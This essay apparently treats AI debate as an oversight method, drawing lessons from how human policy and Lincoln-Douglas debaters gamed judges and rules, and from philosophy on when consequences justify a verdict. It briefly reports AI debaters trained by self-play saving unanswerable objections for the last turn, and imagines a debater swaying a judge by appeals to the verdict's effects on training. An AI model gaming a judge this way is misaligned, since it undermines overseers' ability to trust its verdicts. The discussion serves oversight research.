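*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer design that reverses the burden of proof. Alice breaks her argument into claims, and Bob only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then has to pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins. So if Alice claims A and "A implies F", and neither debater knows which is false, Bob can put 50% on each and Alice can't show that he is wrong.

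They prove that an honest Bob can, on average, beat a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. An honest Alice can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. The design protects against obfuscation but rejects some true answers because their arguments aren't stable, which is a sensible trade when accepting a false answer is more dangerous. In July 2026 they corrected the definition of stability, whose original version had caused an error in the main theorem.

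### Arguing about the convention

A judge who follows a convention does more than report which answer they believe. They vote for 91 because nobody challenged the 23, under a rule meant to make debaters honest. The rule is therefore justified by the training signal, the same consideration that led Collman's judge away from the question. A debater who is losing under the rule can argue, sometimes correctly, that applying it here would teach debaters the wrong lesson. They might say that they conceded the objection only for lack of space, or that the false statement was a harmless slip. Most of Demski's mock debate is already about what the rules require and whom the judge should trust, with hardly any arithmetic.

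Barnes and Christiano deliberately left some room for such disputes. A dishonest debater can make several true claims that together mislead, leaving the opponent no false claim to attack. So they added a question to each round about which answer is better given everything said in that round, and let the debaters argue about that too. They also had judges decide which answer was better rather than whether a claim was true, because truth can be ambiguous. For example, "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false when France has no king. Both changes solve real problems, but "better", like "useful" in the original instruction, still lets a debater appeal to the judge's values or to consequences. Kovařík and Carey suggest a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that it may be harder to judge than the original question.

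Software can enforce much of a convention without relying on the judge, though. It can move the debate to a disputed claim and make the result of the last round decide the whole debate, so that the judge only has to add 7 and 11, for example. Debaters would struggle to influence that answer by appealing to fairness or the future of training. Such appeals are more likely to persuade when the final disagreement is still a matter of judgement, as it often will be on questions about values.

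In 2023, the AI company Anthropic described a different approach, in which nobody prescribes the norms. The debaters learn what convinces the judge, while the judge learns which norms lead to accurate verdicts. But the judge can learn this only from questions whose answers someone already knows. In school debating, where students argue openly about how the judge should vote, there is usually no known answer to check the verdict against.

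## What happened when competitive debaters could argue about what the vote is for?

American students have debated this way for decades. This comes close to a long test of Collman's worry, though nobody planned it as an experiment and it has no control group. The debaters are skilled and badly want to win, the judges will listen to arguments about how to judge, and many of the people involved have written about what happened.

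Policy debate is the older of the two formats that matter most here. Two teams of two compete in each debate, and the resolution, the statement they debate, stays the same for a whole school year. The affirmative team defends the resolution by proposing a plan, and the negative team tries to show that the plan would do more harm than good. Each debater gives an eight-minute speech and later a five-minute rebuttal. The judge then votes for one team, and debaters call this vote the ballot. *The Wild World of Policy Debate* is the transcript of a talk by a former high-school debater who was, by some estimates, among the top 20 in the country. One year, the resolution was that the US government should substantially increase its economic or diplomatic engagement with China, and the speaker's team proposed repealing the Wolf Amendment, which stops the two countries from cooperating in space.

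Whether the United States should repeal the amendment depends partly on what would happen if it did. A negative team that predicts China would steal technology, making war more likely, is therefore addressing the question, even if the prediction is shaky. The drift begins when debaters argue about the effects of the judge's vote instead of the effects of the plan.

### Testing a claim or choosing a policy

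Between the 1960s and the 1980s, debate theorists proposed competing models of the judge's job. One of the best known was David Zarefsky's hypothesis-testing model, which Goodnight and Mitchell (2008) describe in *Forensics as Scholarship*. In this model, the judge treats the resolution as a scientist treats a hypothesis, doubting it until the affirmative has given good reasons for it and the negative has done its best to refute them. If the evidence is mixed, the judge withholds belief.

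The best argument for hypothesis-testing, like the argument for AI debate, is that a claim deserves more confidence if it has survived an able opponent than if nobody has attacked it. The model also makes it harder to defend a plan on its promised benefits alone, because the affirmative has to explain what causes the problem and why present arrangements can't fix it.

Under the rival model, policy-making, the judge acts more like a legislator and compares the advantages and disadvantages of a proposal with those of the alternatives. Michael Greenstein, a debate coach, later defended a version of this in the magazine *Rostrum*. He argued that the text of the plan doesn't change during the debate, so both teams know what they are arguing about. He added that a judge who votes on anything other than the plan may have to reject a plan they know is good, or accept one they know is bad, because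 of how somebody framed it.

Hypothesis-testing lost ground because of what debaters did with it. If the judge is only testing a hypothesis, the negative can suggest several alternatives to the resolution, even contradictory ones, without committing to any. Debaters did this, and did it very fast, and people came to identify the model with the tactics it was used to excuse. Thomas Hollihan, another debate theorist, concluded in 1983 that nobody can assess a model of judging separately from how debaters use it. Goodnight and Mitchell think the idea deserved better and suffered from being treated only as a rule for judging tournaments. But Hollihan's point is hard to dismiss, since even a sensible account of the judge's job can fail because of what it lets debaters do to win.

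### True, or good to act on?

In Lincoln-Douglas debate, one student debates another, usually about values. A typical resolution from 2008 was that it is just for the United States to use military force to prevent nations that pose a military threat from acquiring nuclear weapons. Many judges were truth-testers, who thought their job was to decide whether the resolution was true. The obvious argument for truth-testing is that the resolution is a claim, so judging it by anything other than its truth changes the subject.

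In *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Lincoln-Douglas Debate*, Nelson (2008) objected that truth-testing rewards evasion. If the negative only has to stop the affirmative from proving the resolution, it can argue that morality doesn't exist, or that nobody can trust human reason. The negative has an almost endless supply of such objections, while the affirmative has a single statement to defend. Nelson, who ran a school debate programme, wanted judges to compare worlds instead. The affirmative defends a world in which people live by the resolution, the negative defends one in which they don't, and the judge picks the more desirable one. A general doubt about morality gives no reason to prefer either world, so it should no longer win.

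Palmer (2008) replied in *Truth, Comparison, and Justification in LD Debate* by explaining what each view commits the affirmative to, and then proposed another view.

| View of the judge's job | What the affirmative has to show |
|---|---|
| Truth-testing | The resolution is true. |
| Comparative worlds | People ought to act as though the resolution is true. |
| Best justification | The resolution is better justified than its denial. |

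Palmer pointed out that comparing worlds doesn't rule out the sceptic's argument. If there are no facts about what anyone ought to do, then it isn't a fact that people ought to act as though the resolution is true. Comparing worlds also lets judges vote on something other than whether the resolution is true. A judge could agree that using force would be just, but vote against the resolution because countries sometimes do better by acting unjustly.

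That gap may be small enough to accept when the debate is about values, but it is too large when the question is whether the farmers' compound is toxic. If farmers who believed the compound was toxic would handle all their chemicals more carefully, a judge who compared worlds could answer "yes" even though the compound was harmless. Comparing worlds is reasonable when the aim is to choose a belief for its effects, but it is a very unreliable way to find out whether the compound is toxic.

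Palmer's own proposal, best justification, suits factual questions better. Suppose you have often seen a friend drive a Volvo, her family says it is hers, and you have seen the registration papers. Then someone tells you she borrowed it from her brother. That would settle the matter if it were true, but you would probably be right to keep believing the car is hers. Likewise, a weak argument that would refute the resolution if sound shouldn't win just because the other side failed to answer it. Best justification therefore requires judges to decide how good an argument is, which many thought they weren't supposed to do.

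Under comparative worlds, the judge compares worlds in which people follow different principles. The ballot changes nothing in either world, so this isn't an appeal to the verdict's consequences. But many of Nelson's reasons for adopting the view concern what it would teach students, since the purpose of school debate is to teach. When coaches defend a way of judging by its effects on students, it isn't surprising that students do the same during a debate.

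### From the plan to the ballot

Debaters got there through the kritik, an argument that attacks the assumptions, language or morality of the other side's case instead of its stated claims. *An Introduction to the "Kritik"* (Bennett, 1996) dates the kritik's arrival in policy debate to 1991, although others put it in the 1980s. Many kritiks begin by attacking "fiat", the convention that everyone imagines the plan being carried out and asks whether that would be good. The reasoning goes like this.

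1. No government will adopt the plan because a debate judge voted for it.
2. What the debaters say in the room is real, and may affect the people who hear it.
3. Real effects matter more than imaginary ones.
4. So the judge should vote on what the debaters' words and assumptions do, before considering the plan.

Bennett gives the example of a team that warns of nuclear war. Its opponents might reply that debaters talk about nuclear war so often that people have stopped finding it horrifying, which makes such a war more likely. The opponents don't have to show that the team's plan is bad or offer a better one. They ask the judge to vote against the team for talking that way, and Bennett expects them to rely partly on the judge's urge to punish.

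In Collman's argument, the good expected from a verdict has to be large enough to outweigh the judge's attachment to the rules. Here any real benefit is enough, because if the million lives saved by the plan are imaginary, they count for nothing. Even a slight change in how four teenage debaters talk about war would then outweigh them.

The argument goes wrong at the third step. Fiat is a way of asking whether a plan would be good, regardless of whether anybody will adopt it, and a judge can use it without believing that they run the government. The fact that the ballot won't change US policy matters only to a judge who has already decided to vote based on what the ballot will bring about, and the kritik was supposed to establish that judges should vote that way.

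Not every kritik does this. The most common kind, according to the speaker in *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, accuses the affirmative of supporting capitalism. If the negative argues that cooperation with China would spread global capitalism and that capitalism can't deal with climate change, it is still predicting what the plan would do. Greenstein would allow that, and would also allow an argument that officials would carry out the plan badly because of how the affirmative described it. But the speaker also recalls arguments that a team should lose because adding up harms and benefits treats people as numbers and makes the debaters bad people. That argument appeals to the judge's values, and it would work equally well whether or not the plan was good.

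Debaters can also tell the judge directly what the vote is for, which they call a role-of-the-ballot claim. The speaker's extreme example is that the judge should vote for whichever team "best dismantles global capitalism". In one of the speaker's own debates, the judge's role was to analyse the "libidinal investments" of the affirmative's first speech before considering whether its plan was a good idea. The speaker admits to not really knowing what this meant, but says it seemed to work. The speaker used psychoanalytic arguments in every round and won 95% of them, though a debater that good would presumably have won many rounds with other arguments too.

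### Cancelling eight minutes

Suppose the affirmative uses its eight-minute speech to show that cooperation in space would make an accidental war less likely. The negative doesn't dispute any of this, but says the judge should vote for the team that does most to oppose capitalism, and quotes someone who claims this is the most educational use of a debate. If the judge agrees, the affirmative has used its speech on a question the judge no longer has to decide, an advantage debaters sum up as "meta is better."

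Some invented numbers show why a losing team would try it. Say the affirmative has a 90% chance of winning a debate about the plan, but only a 10% chance of winning under the negative's new standard. If the judge is equally likely to choose either standard, the affirmative's overall chance is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

so the negative has gone from one chance in ten to an even chance without saying a word about space. Even if the judge adopts the new standard only a quarter of the time, the negative's chance rises from 10% to 30%. The calculation ignores the speaking time that the tactic uses up, but a team with little hope of winning on the plan has little else to do with the time. The affirmative, meanwhile, has to defend both the plan and the standard that makes the plan relevant.

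The negative may even spend less time on an argument than its opponents do. The speaker had a short argument that communication is impossible, because every message needs a reply to confirm that it arrived, and that reply needs its own reply, without end. It took 30 seconds to read, and confused opponents often spent a minute answering it. A good team would say "obviously we can communicate" and move on, but a less confident team couldn't rule out that the negative would bring the argument back later in a more serious form.

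Judges in policy debate are supposed to be *tabula rasa*, or blank slates, with no preconceptions about what is true, what is good, or what counts as a real argument. A judge who follows this rule can't throw out a claim about the role of the ballot, because that would require a prior view of what the ballot is for. So the judge treats the claim like any other disputed point and asks which team argued it better. The speaker says a judge might tell a team that its argument was very dumb and still vote for that team because the opponents hadn't answered it.

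The instruction conflates neutrality about the topic with neutrality about what the debate is meant to decide. A judge can have no opinion about China and still have a firm one about what the vote is for. Palmer observed that a judge with no fixed norms would have no basis for evaluating a proposal to adopt new ones. In practice, these judges do have a fixed norm, that an unanswered argument wins. This is close to the conventions Demski considered for AI debates, and it rewards whatever arguments the opponent is most likely to miss.

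Judges who do refuse may also get fewer debates to judge. At many tournaments, the debaters rank the judges beforehand, and software tries to give each team a judge it ranked highly. In 2003, a former Lincoln-Douglas champion complained about the treatment of an acquaintance who had criticised recent trends in the format. The acquaintance then volunteered to judge at a large Texas tournament he had once won, and teams struck him from every panel on the last day.

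### The case for arguing about the rules

In 2013, a pair from Emporia State University became the first team to win both main college policy debate championships, the National Debate Tournament and the Cross Examination Debate Association's tournament, in the same season. Smith (2020) notes in *The Kritik-Focus Model of Debate* that they won both finals on the affirmative side, with kritiks. At first, mostly negative teams had used kritiks, against the affirmative's plan. By 2013, a team assigned to defend the resolution could win the biggest debates of the year with a kritik of policy debate itself.

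According to a reader on the website MetaFilter, the winning argument in *NDT 2013* was that racial and sexual minorities have different experiences from most people and are underrepresented in debate, so the whole process is invalid and the judge should vote for Emporia. The reader found this evasive, since the team could have used its place in the final to show how policy suffers when minorities have no say in it. The summary is an outsider's and probably unkind, but the objection is fair. Underrepresentation is a good reason to change debate, but the team needs a further argument to show that it is also a reason for one team to beat another.

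Smith gives part of that further argument. Debate organisations choose the resolution by vote, and Smith says that powerful, traditional and mostly white schools vote together, so the controversies that matter to other teams never become the topic. Teams that can't choose the question can at least read it broadly. This defence has some merit, because somebody has to pick the questions in any debate, and a debater who refuses to answer one may be objecting to how they were picked. But that objection is a reason to change who picks the questions, even though doing so is harder than winning a round.

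Smith also argues that kritiks are educational, because students who argue about race, gender and philosophy read widely across academic fields and have to examine assumptions they would otherwise leave alone. One former debater told Smith that people forget the details of missile defence policy but keep the change in perspective. *Nobody Knows the Trouble I See* similarly praises arguments that make students responsible for how they argue and for how their words affect social justice. Smith interviewed twelve people and used six of the interviews. Several interviewees came from a poll of ten successful coaches and debaters and others from Smith's own contacts, so the interviews are good evidence of what people value in kritiks but not of how much students learn from them.

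The older, blank-slate way of judging also had drawbacks. Tiffany Dillard-Knox, who directs debate at the University of Louisville, told Smith that judges used to tolerate racist and sexist arguments because "literally anything went". Judges now penalise debaters who create a hostile environment, which shows that judges can refuse an argument when enough of them decide to.

The defenders still want limits on what debaters can talk about. Smith would require a good-faith connection to the topic. If debaters would describe the year's topic to a stranger as "military alliances", Smith would allow an attack on militarism. But Smith considers it bad faith for a team to retreat to the edge of the topic to avoid a real debate. William Repko, a coach at Michigan State University who has reservations about Smith's model, told Smith that some affirmative teams defend only their own opinion, not a view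 from the literature.

Other former debaters defend policy debate more modestly, saying it is to persuasion roughly what fencing is to fighting, a stylised sport that develops useful abilities even though nobody would use it in earnest. That is a good defence of a school activity, but it doesn't help anybody who plans to act on the verdict.

### Rules that became arguments

Policy debate's rules on evidence once required debaters to read direct quotations from their sources. Shorter quotations are faster to read, and by the time of *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, debaters were highlighting scattered words in a paragraph and reading only those. Everyone knew that this wasn't really quoting the source, but both teams did it, so nobody objected. As a result, a quotation no longer had to mean what its source meant. In one debate, the opponents accused the speaker's team of using the offensive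 word "reservation", and produced a source to prove it was offensive. The source was about the phrase "off the reservation", but they had shrunk "off the" until it was barely visible and highlighted the remaining word, and the speaker's team didn't notice.

Lincoln-Douglas has a written description of the judge's task, but people who disagreed about judging also disagreed about what the description meant. In the version Nelson quotes, from the National Forensic League, which ran the format, no question of values is entirely true or false, and the better debater proves their side "more valid as a general principle". Nelson took this as a rejection of truth-testing. But a truth-tester could reply that "more valid" means "more likely to be true", and Palmer's best-justification view fits the wording at least as well. Four years later, Ritter, Paulsen and colleagues (2012) were still arguing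 in *The National Journal of Speech & Debate* about what the rules implied, and one of their articles called truth-testing a straw man.

Policy debaters can raise two objections when the other team leaves the topic. In a topicality argument, they claim that the other team's plan falls outside the resolution. In a framework argument, they claim that the debate ought to be about certain things and that the judge should therefore ignore others. The objecting team has to spend speaking time on the argument and win it, because the judge doesn't call violations the way a basketball referee calls fouls.

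This gives the other side a chance to answer, sometimes ingeniously. A team accused of unfairness for ignoring the resolution might reply that debate is a bad activity that turns students into pawns of capitalism. If the opponents point out that the team came to the tournament anyway, it says it is taking debate down from the inside. The speaker's own team won a lot of debates against opponents who wanted it to be predictable by arguing that the demand for predictability had caused the war on terror, and that the opponents had therefore caused the war.

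In about 2009, Greenstein estimated that teams had argued over the framework in more than three-quarters of the roughly 200 policy debates he had judged in the past year. He was writing from memory, and his debates may not have been typical. But if there was a rule about what the debate was for, debaters clearly didn't treat it as settled. He also reported that judges of every persuasion hated these arguments because every team read the same stale ones.

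A team's strategy determines whether it tries to enforce the topic. Smith looked at some of the leading college teams of 2020. The top one, from Berkeley, faced kritik affirmatives in ten of its roughly forty debates on the negative side and answered every one with topicality or framework. Two others in the top five, from Kansas and Berkeley, didn't use either argument all year and prepared more than a dozen kritiks instead. There is now a dispute about whether enforcing the topic is itself a way to avoid a subject. Smith thinks teams rely on topicality and framework to avoid uncomfortable subjects, and wants judges to make these arguments harder to win as a first resort.

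One debater from around 2010 recalls sometimes spending four and a half minutes of a five-minute rebuttal on an appeal to keep debate about policy, and winning with it about as often as with other arguments of this general type. The appeal therefore worked like another argument rather than a binding rule. The team argued that debate trains future political leaders, so the judge should vote to stop it from straying from policy. To bring the debate back to the plan, the team had to tell the judge what good the ballot would do.

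Nelson saw these disputes as a strength. If debaters can object to unfair arguments, the threat of an objection should discourage people from making them, and debates should return to the topic in the long run. Lawyers also argue about procedure and about what a judge should tell the jury, though in court somebody with authority settles the dispute. The threat of objections doesn't seem to have deterred debaters at the top level. One count of recorded semifinals and finals at the Tournament of Champions, a leading high-school event, found critical theory in about two-thirds of the policy debates and almost half of the Lincoln-Douglas debates between 2015 and 2023. Critical theory decided fewer debates than that, because negative teams often open with half a dozen unrelated arguments, some lasting a minute or less, and then pursue whichever one their opponents answer worst. It can also be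 relevant to the topic. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that debaters had learned to avoid such arguments.

The rules that lasted best are the ones that take no judgement to apply, such as having two sides and a time limit for each speech. In theory a debater can argue about those too, but the time limits usually hold.

### New formats and different judges

When a debate format drifts too far, people start another. The National Forensic League introduced Lincoln-Douglas debate in 1979, partly in reaction to the speed and technicality of policy debate. The new format, which used a different kind of resolution, avoided those problems for perhaps twenty years. By 2003, critics were complaining that Lincoln-Douglas students spoke too fast for an ordinary listener to follow, buried their opponents in jargon, and won by exploiting debate conventions or attacking each other's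 character instead of discussing the resolution.

Public Forum, which the league introduced in 2002 and designed so that ordinary adults could judge it, has drifted less so far. Smith says Emporia's success encouraged kritiks there as well. But a coach and judge with ten years in the format estimated more recently that, in at least 90% of its tournaments, a debater could win without knowing any critical theory or how to answer it. That is one person's guess, and Public Forum is more than twenty years younger than Lincoln-Douglas, so it could just be earlier in the same process.

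If the difference is real, the judges are the most likely cause. Bennett warned debaters in 1996 that kritiks easily confuse judges from outside debate and that some experienced judges dislike them, so a team should find out who is judging before using one. Debaters take this advice seriously, using an argument when they expect it to win and dropping it when they don't, whatever the rules say. Complaints about Lincoln-Douglas also pointed to the judges. One critic blamed tournaments for hiring recent debaters as judges, and proposed using more coaches, parents and other adults, and no longer letting teams rank or strike judges. The critic thought a bus driver could judge a debate about ethics perfectly well and would be harder to impress with jargon.

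Lay judges may be more partial or more easily swayed by a pleasant voice, and it would be odd to choose judges for an AI system because they can't follow a complicated argument. But debaters have no reason to learn a kritik if the judge won't vote for one, and nobody has to define what a kritik is.

Some critics have left to start their own leagues. FIRE's *Can you still have a debate in high school debate?* introduces James Fishback, who wrote the essay "At high school debates, debate is no longer allowed" and founded Incubate Debate, which runs free tournaments for students in Florida. A new league can recruit judges who share its founders' idea of debate, but it also attracts students who want to debate that way. Even if all the students kept to the topic, it would be hard to tell whether the rules, the judges or the students themselves were the reason.

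### Should AI debates borrow these formats?

In 2026, several former debaters, some of whom now work on AI debate, discussed this in an online forum. A former policy debater had noticed that AI systems trained by self-play were saving their best objection for the last turn, when nobody could answer it. Policy debate addresses this by allowing new arguments only in the opening speeches and requiring debaters to stick to existing arguments in the rebuttals. The debater suggested that AI debates could borrow this rule, along with cross-examination and separate speaking roles.

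The former debaters who work on AI debate were less keen. They thought human debating was more useful for showing what goes wrong than for suggesting remedies. One of them, a former world champion in a different style, pointed out that human debaters speak faster and misuse impressive phrases like "structural reasons" because judges reward it. He or she said something similar happens in AI debates. Another objected that the formats under the most competitive pressure had lost nearly all their rules except those setting two sides, the speaking times and a resolution that people often don't debate.

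They also had a technical objection. Alice and Bob never have to write out every partial sum in their list of numbers, but human debaters have to present their whole case in the opening speeches. Theorists believe an AI debate with that restriction would cover a much smaller class of problems. Giving the two sides different roles could also make self-play less useful and the results harder to analyse.

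The former policy debater accepted much of this, but thought people should refine a rule that fails instead of going back to something simpler. That is reasonable, and the rule against new arguments shows how much refining it might take. In *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, the speaker describes exploiting that rule. In an early speech, the team would bury one obscure sentence about people secretly enjoying their failure to get what they want. If the opponents didn't respond, the team would announce in a rebuttal that this had been its main point all along. It would argue that the opponents had conceded that they enjoyed failing, so they didn't really want to save the world and should lose. By then, the rule barred the opponents from replying with a new argument.

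A researcher in the forum suggested a stricter version for AI debaters. Each side would have to present its complete case at the start, and could add arguments later only in direct response to something new. That would make it harder to hide the main point, provided the judge could notice even a small omission. Another possibility was to let a debater give up part of its reward for an extra round, so that it could always reply to a last-minute objection. Software could enforce that rule without a decision from the judge.

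AI developers have some advantages over debate leagues. They choose the judges, so debaters can't strike the strict ones, and they don't have to ask judges to be blank slates. They can also test their rules on questions with known answers, which debate leagues mostly can't. But student debaters get tired, graduate and feel embarrassed, which can limit how far they push the rules. The speaker recalls that many debaters hadn't realised how far they could go, and dropped a silly argument as soon as the other team called it obviously dumb. A system trained only to win would have no such reason to drop an argument that was working.

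## When are consequences a proper reason for a ruling?

A developer who wants judges to disregard consequences has to specify which ones. A rule against every mention of consequences would be useless, because nobody can debate whether to ban the farmers' compound without discussing what a ban would do. A workable rule has to distinguish proper appeals to consequences from improper ones, and philosophers have spent decades trying to work out how.

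The plainest improper appeal to consequences is the fallacy *argumentum ad consequentiam*, which is arguing that a claim is true because something good would follow from it, or false because something bad would. In 1980, six men serving life sentences for the Birmingham pub bombings were suing the police for beating them, and the English judge Lord Denning refused to let the case go on. He reasoned that if the men won, it would mean that the police had lied and used violence and that the convictions were wrong, which he called "an appalling vista". But how appalling that would be has no bearing on whether the police beat the men. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1991.

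Strictly speaking, though, Denning concluded that the case should stop, which is a decision, and consequences are often a good reason for a decision. Garssen and van Eemeren, in *And then you are left holding the baby!*, note that people condemn the fallacy of appealing to consequences when they see a clear case but often miss it in real arguments. They argue that this is because it can look like a legitimate argument about what to do. The resemblance is even closer when a debater says "vote for me, because the vote will do good", since voting is something the judge does.

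### Reasons to believe and reasons to vote

Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, uses a murder mystery to explain the difference. The butler wanted revenge, which is a reason to believe he did it. Now suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that he did it, and you are a terrible liar. Believing in his guilt would save your life, which is a strong reason to believe it, but it isn't evidence that he did it. Philosophers call the butler's motive an evidential reason and the mob's threat a practical one, and many say practical reasons are the wrong kind for belief.

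On this account, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. The revenge bears on whether the butler did it, while the threat bears only on whether it would be good to think so. Whether a reason bears on the question is separate from how strong it is. Hieronymi's *The Use of Reasons in Thought* (2013) gives the example of someone who expects a good day because they are a Capricorn, which is a bad reason of the right kind. The fact that the belief would cheer them up is a fairly good reason of the wrong kind. So a judge can't detect improper appeals by looking for weak arguments. Bob's plan for preventing human extinction may be an excellent reason to reward him, but it is no reason to doubt that 2 + 2 is 4.

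If the judge only had to form a belief, the benefits of believing a claim would be irrelevant, because they don't bear on whether it is true. But a verdict is an action, and Hieronymi argues that nobody can divide reasons for action this way, because anything that counts in favour of doing something bears on whether to do it. If the judge's question is "How should I vote?", the good that a vote would do is as relevant as the evidence.

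A role can still exclude some reasons. A referee might prevent a riot by letting the home team win, but the job doesn't allow it. Logic alone doesn't determine which reasons a judge may consider, so Bob's appeal can't be dismissed as a fallacy. The limits have to come from the job that developers give the judge. A role excludes reasons only for someone who stays in it, so Collman's judge can abandon the instructions without making any mistake in reasoning.

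The conventions that Demski and Christiano discussed are easier to defend. They require the judge to suppose that an unchallenged claim is true, not to believe it, and Hieronymi points out that "it would advance the argument" is a good reason to suppose something.

### How sure is sure enough?

Developers might define the judge's job narrowly, as accepting a claim if the evidence is good enough. Consequences would still affect the ruling, for a reason that *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) sets out.

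1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. The scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. How serious a mistake would be is a question of values.

A scientist should be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Even after Hans Bethe calculated that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was infinitesimally small, as Douglas reports in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, somebody had to decide that it was small enough.

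A short calculation gives the standard. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, L1 the loss from accepting it if it is false, and L2 the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L1. Rejecting it is a mistake with probability p, so the expected loss is p × L2. The judge should accept the claim when

(1 − p) × L1 < p × L2.

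Adding p × L1 to both sides gives L1 < p × (L1 + L2), so the judge should accept when

p > L1 ÷ (L1 + L2).

Now suppose Alice says the farmers' compound is safe, Bob says it isn't, and the evidence makes it 80% likely that Alice is right.

| L1 : L2 | Probability required | Ruling on "safe" at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% | Accept |
| 4 : 1 | 80% | Exactly balanced |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | Reject |
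| 99 : 1 | 99% | Reject |

Bob can win this debate without discussing chemistry, by persuading the judge that wrongly calling the compound safe would be more than four times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe. If the probability that Alice is right is p, he needs a ratio of more than p ÷ (1 − p), so at 99% he would need a ratio of more than 99. Stronger evidence for Alice raises the ratio he needs, but no evidence short of certainty makes it impossible for him to win this way. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who replied to Rudner three years later, gave an extreme example in which knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, so it is rational to look even when the chance of success is about one in a thousand.

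The judge should listen to Bob, because 80% isn't enough for something that may end up in children's food. Alice can reply that without the compound, farmers will lose their crops and people will go hungry, which is also relevant. But the debate is now about how to weigh a child's illness against a lost harvest, and the judge may be much easier to sway on that than on toxicology.

### Would it follow even if the answer were wrong?

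The formula suggests a test for improper appeals. L1 and L2 are both losses from mistakes, whereas an appeal to the verdict's consequences usually promises something that will happen whether or not the verdict is right. Call that gain G and add it to the case for accepting the claim. (This is an extension of the formula for illustration, and doesn't come from Rudner or Douglas.) The judge should then accept when

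p > (L1 − G) ÷ (L1 + L2).

With losses of 9 and 1, a gain of 1 lowers the required probability from 90% to 80%. A gain of 9 lowers it to zero, so any chance that the claim is true is enough.

A consequence is a proper reason for a ruling only if it depends on which answer is true. Bob may argue that a verdict of "safe" would lead to sick children, because that happens only if the compound is toxic. But the judge should ignore the argument that a verdict of "toxic" might teach future systems to be careful with chemicals, because it might do so even if the compound is harmless.

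In *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, Elliott (2011) suggests sharpening Douglas's distinction between the two roles of values in much the same way. Values would have an indirect role when they concern the consequences of error, and a direct role otherwise. But Elliott asks why only the consequences of error should count. Someone who wants the best outcome would weigh all the consequences of accepting a claim, whether or not it is true, and would have no reason to draw the distinction. As Elliott reads her, Douglas holds scientists responsible for avoiding reckless or negligent harm, but not for producing the best possible results. That view is debatable for scientists in general, but easier to accept for a judge whom developers have asked only for the correct answer.

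Elliott also doubts that anyone can enforce the distinction. A scientist accused of treating a political benefit as evidence can reply that they only set a different standard of proof, or that they accept the theory as a basis for action without believing it. Even the scientist may not know which description is correct.

Debaters can disguise their appeals too. Bob might say, "If you wrongly call this compound safe, future systems will become careless." This sounds like a consequence of error, although a correct verdict of "safe" might make them just as careless. But Alice can point that out, and she could gain a reward by doing so. Bob's argument is also in the transcript, whereas a scientist's motives are hidden. The test should therefore work better on what debaters say than on what judges think. The test is still only one proposal. According to *The new demarcation problem*, philosophers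 now broadly agree that values have a necessary role at the core of science, and should turn to working out which influences are legitimate.

Some effects on training pass the test, such as the harm that Elasky and colleagues saw in approving a wrong answer. But developers know about that harm before the debate begins and can allow for it when they set the standard of proof, so the debaters don't need to argue about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes a similar suggestion about science, which the philosopher Isaac Levi made in 1960. He suggested that scientists commit themselves to shared standards when they join the profession, such as rejecting a statistical hypothesis at the 5% level, and don't choose a new standard for each result. Values then affect the standard instead of the individual ruling. The drawback is that a shared standard strict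 enough for claims about drugs is needlessly strict for claims about belt buckles.

### Leaving the losses to someone else

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used Rudner's premise to argue against his conclusion. If scientists can't accept a hypothesis without weighing the consequences of error, Jeffrey argued, then accepting hypotheses isn't their job. They should report how probable each hypothesis is and leave the decisions to others.

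Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the claim outright would mislead one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the scientist would then reject the claim even though the evidence is strong enough for the monkey. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough.

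The argument is even stronger for general claims with many uses. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which computer models tried to predict how people's lives would turn out, mostly with poor results. If people wrongly conclude from this that lives are hard to predict, social policies may be less effective than they could be. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that harm the people they are supposed to help. Such a result might influence many decisions, and no single estimate of the harm from each error fits them all.

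Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 0.8 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.8, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Douglas agrees that estimating uncertainty only moves the value judgement to the estimate itself, and adds that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics don't address the point. Jeffrey does address it at the end of his paper, where he answers that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This seems right as far as it goes. Someone who will bet at up to 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating expresses a degree of belief of 0.8 without first having to accept a theory about their own beliefs. But Jeffrey admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that the lack of one might be fatal to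 it.

Douglas makes a better objection, that values can affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats different doses of dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and disagreed about how many rats had cancer. Calling too many doubtful slides cancerous leads to needless regulation, and calling too few leads to weak regulation. Maine weakened its water-quality standards after an industry-sponsored review of the slides. Steele also defends Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, using a more general assumption about the form in which scientists report results.

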